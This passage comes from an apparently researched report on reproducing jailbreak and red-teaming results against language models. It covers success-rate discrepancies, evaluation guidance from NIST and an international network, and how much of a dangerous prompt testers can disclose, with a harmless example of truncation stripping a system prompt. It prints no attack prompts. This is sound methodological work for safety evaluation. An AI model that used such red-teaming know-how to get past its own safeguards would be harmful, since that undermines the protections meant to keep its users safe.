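That average makes the agreement look closer than it was, because attacks that did better cancel out attacks that did worse. The average gap was 5.7 points, ignoring direction. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and six of the 30 attacks differed by more than 10 points.

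The procedure also favoured a high average. If a repeated attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another program looked for errors and revised the code. It did not check attacks that exceeded the published rate by that much, though a fairer test would have. Without the revisions, which affected six attacks, the average gap would have been roughly −1.5 to −2 points.

Fang and colleagues then rebuilt five attacks with and without the original authors' code:

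| Source | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Published papers | 77.0% |
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 66.5% |
| Rebuilt from the paper and the code | 86.3% |

The code mainly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default values and the required answer format. For one attack, it raised the rate by 48.6 points. But it did not bring the average much closer to the published figure. The average went from about 10 points too low to about 9 points too high, partly because the rebuilt versions retried failed steps more reliably. The five attacks were also not chosen at random, since the researchers included those with the largest gains.

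A reproduction can closely match the original success rate even though its procedure was different. For three of the 30 attacks, people had judged the original answers and GPT-4o judged the new ones. Two procedures can have similar success rates while succeeding on different requests, so a proper check compares the outcomes request by request.

Many papers don't publish enough for someone else to reproduce their findings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and that the code released with them often left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Nguyen and colleagues include a long list of records to keep, including failed calls and retries, but acknowledge that some of these records may not exist for their own study.

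### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks independent evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and judge verdicts, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and all settings. Evaluators should also document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. The Network, a group of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published this advice in July 2026.

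The guide also recommends always scoring every model the same way, but it allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This suits red teaming, where an attacker would adapt to the target. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on one set of test items and measure the final result on a separate set. A red team that reports success on the same requests it used to refine an attack will probably overstate how well the attack works on new ones.

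The guide explicitly excludes red teaming, even automated tests of refusals. Its advice on record-keeping applies equally to red teaming, but it does not cover problems specific to attacks, such as counting attempts or handling dangerous prompts.

NIST's guidance is similarly incomplete for this purpose. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST published in January 2026, invited comments on draft voluntary practices and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In November, Hamin (2026) set out common terms for attacks and defences in the NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which should at least make terms more consistent across reports. NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in the same month.

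According to the International Network's guide, an appendix to the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity.

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Readers can judge a refusal rate in a system card by the same tests as one in a research paper. If the card doesn't give the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and the safeguards in use, readers can't use the rate to compare the model with another company's. Those details also matter to outside evaluators, because the guide advises them to check their set-up against the developer's published scores.

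### When the prompt itself is dangerous

A complete record of a successful attack can also serve as instructions for repeating it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier, but they released the code and call for responsible use. Nguyen and colleagues print their 50 harmful requests but none of the harmful answers. They recommend that researchers keep enough information for an audit and handle sensitive outputs with care.

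A tester who withholds a prompt can still publish the harmless parts of the record, including the model version, temperature, output limit, number of attempts, the judge's error rates and the outcome for each numbered request. Outsiders can then check the statistics and see whether two rates are comparable, but they can't confirm that a particular failure happened without seeing the prompt and the answer.

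A list of token numbers is as sensitive as the prompt itself, because anyone with the tokeniser can decode it. With an open model, withholding only the answers gives little protection, because anyone with the prompt and settings can generate them again.

Leaving out the code also gives only weak protection. Fang and colleagues' system rebuilt eight attacks from the text of papers alone, and most of them came within 10 points of the published rate. When an attack's code is too dangerous to publish, a detailed description of how the attack works may be too dangerous as well.

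Testers can choose between several levels of disclosure:

| What the tester shares | What others can check |
|---|---|
| settings, judge, attempts and outcomes, but no prompts | the statistics, and whether two rates are comparable |
| the same, plus a hash of each prompt and answer | later, that nobody has changed them |
| the full record, privately, with the developer or a trusted institute | that the failure happens again, if the recipient reruns the test |
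| the full record, publicly | everything, unless the model has changed |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different code, so publishing the hash commits the tester to one version of the file without revealing its contents. The tester should add some random text to each file before hashing it, because someone could otherwise guess a short prompt and check the guess by hashing it.

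Sharing a prompt privately depends on trust in the recipient. A developer benefits from a low failure rate, so confirmation from an independent institute is more convincing than the developer's own. Confirmation on a hosted service should also happen quickly, before the developer fixes the problem or retires the model. After a fix, publishing the prompt is safer for that service, though the same prompt may still work on other models.

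Commercial terms of service can prevent a rerun. Monteuuis and colleagues tested jailbreaks only on open models because testing hosted ones would probably have broken the providers' rules.

Testers can often demonstrate the mechanism behind a dangerous finding with a harmless substitute. For example, to show that truncation removes a system prompt, a tester can publish every detail of a test in which the system prompt is an instruction to answer in French. Anyone can check whether the instruction disappears, but measuring how often the model gives harmful answers without its safety instructions still requires harmful requests.
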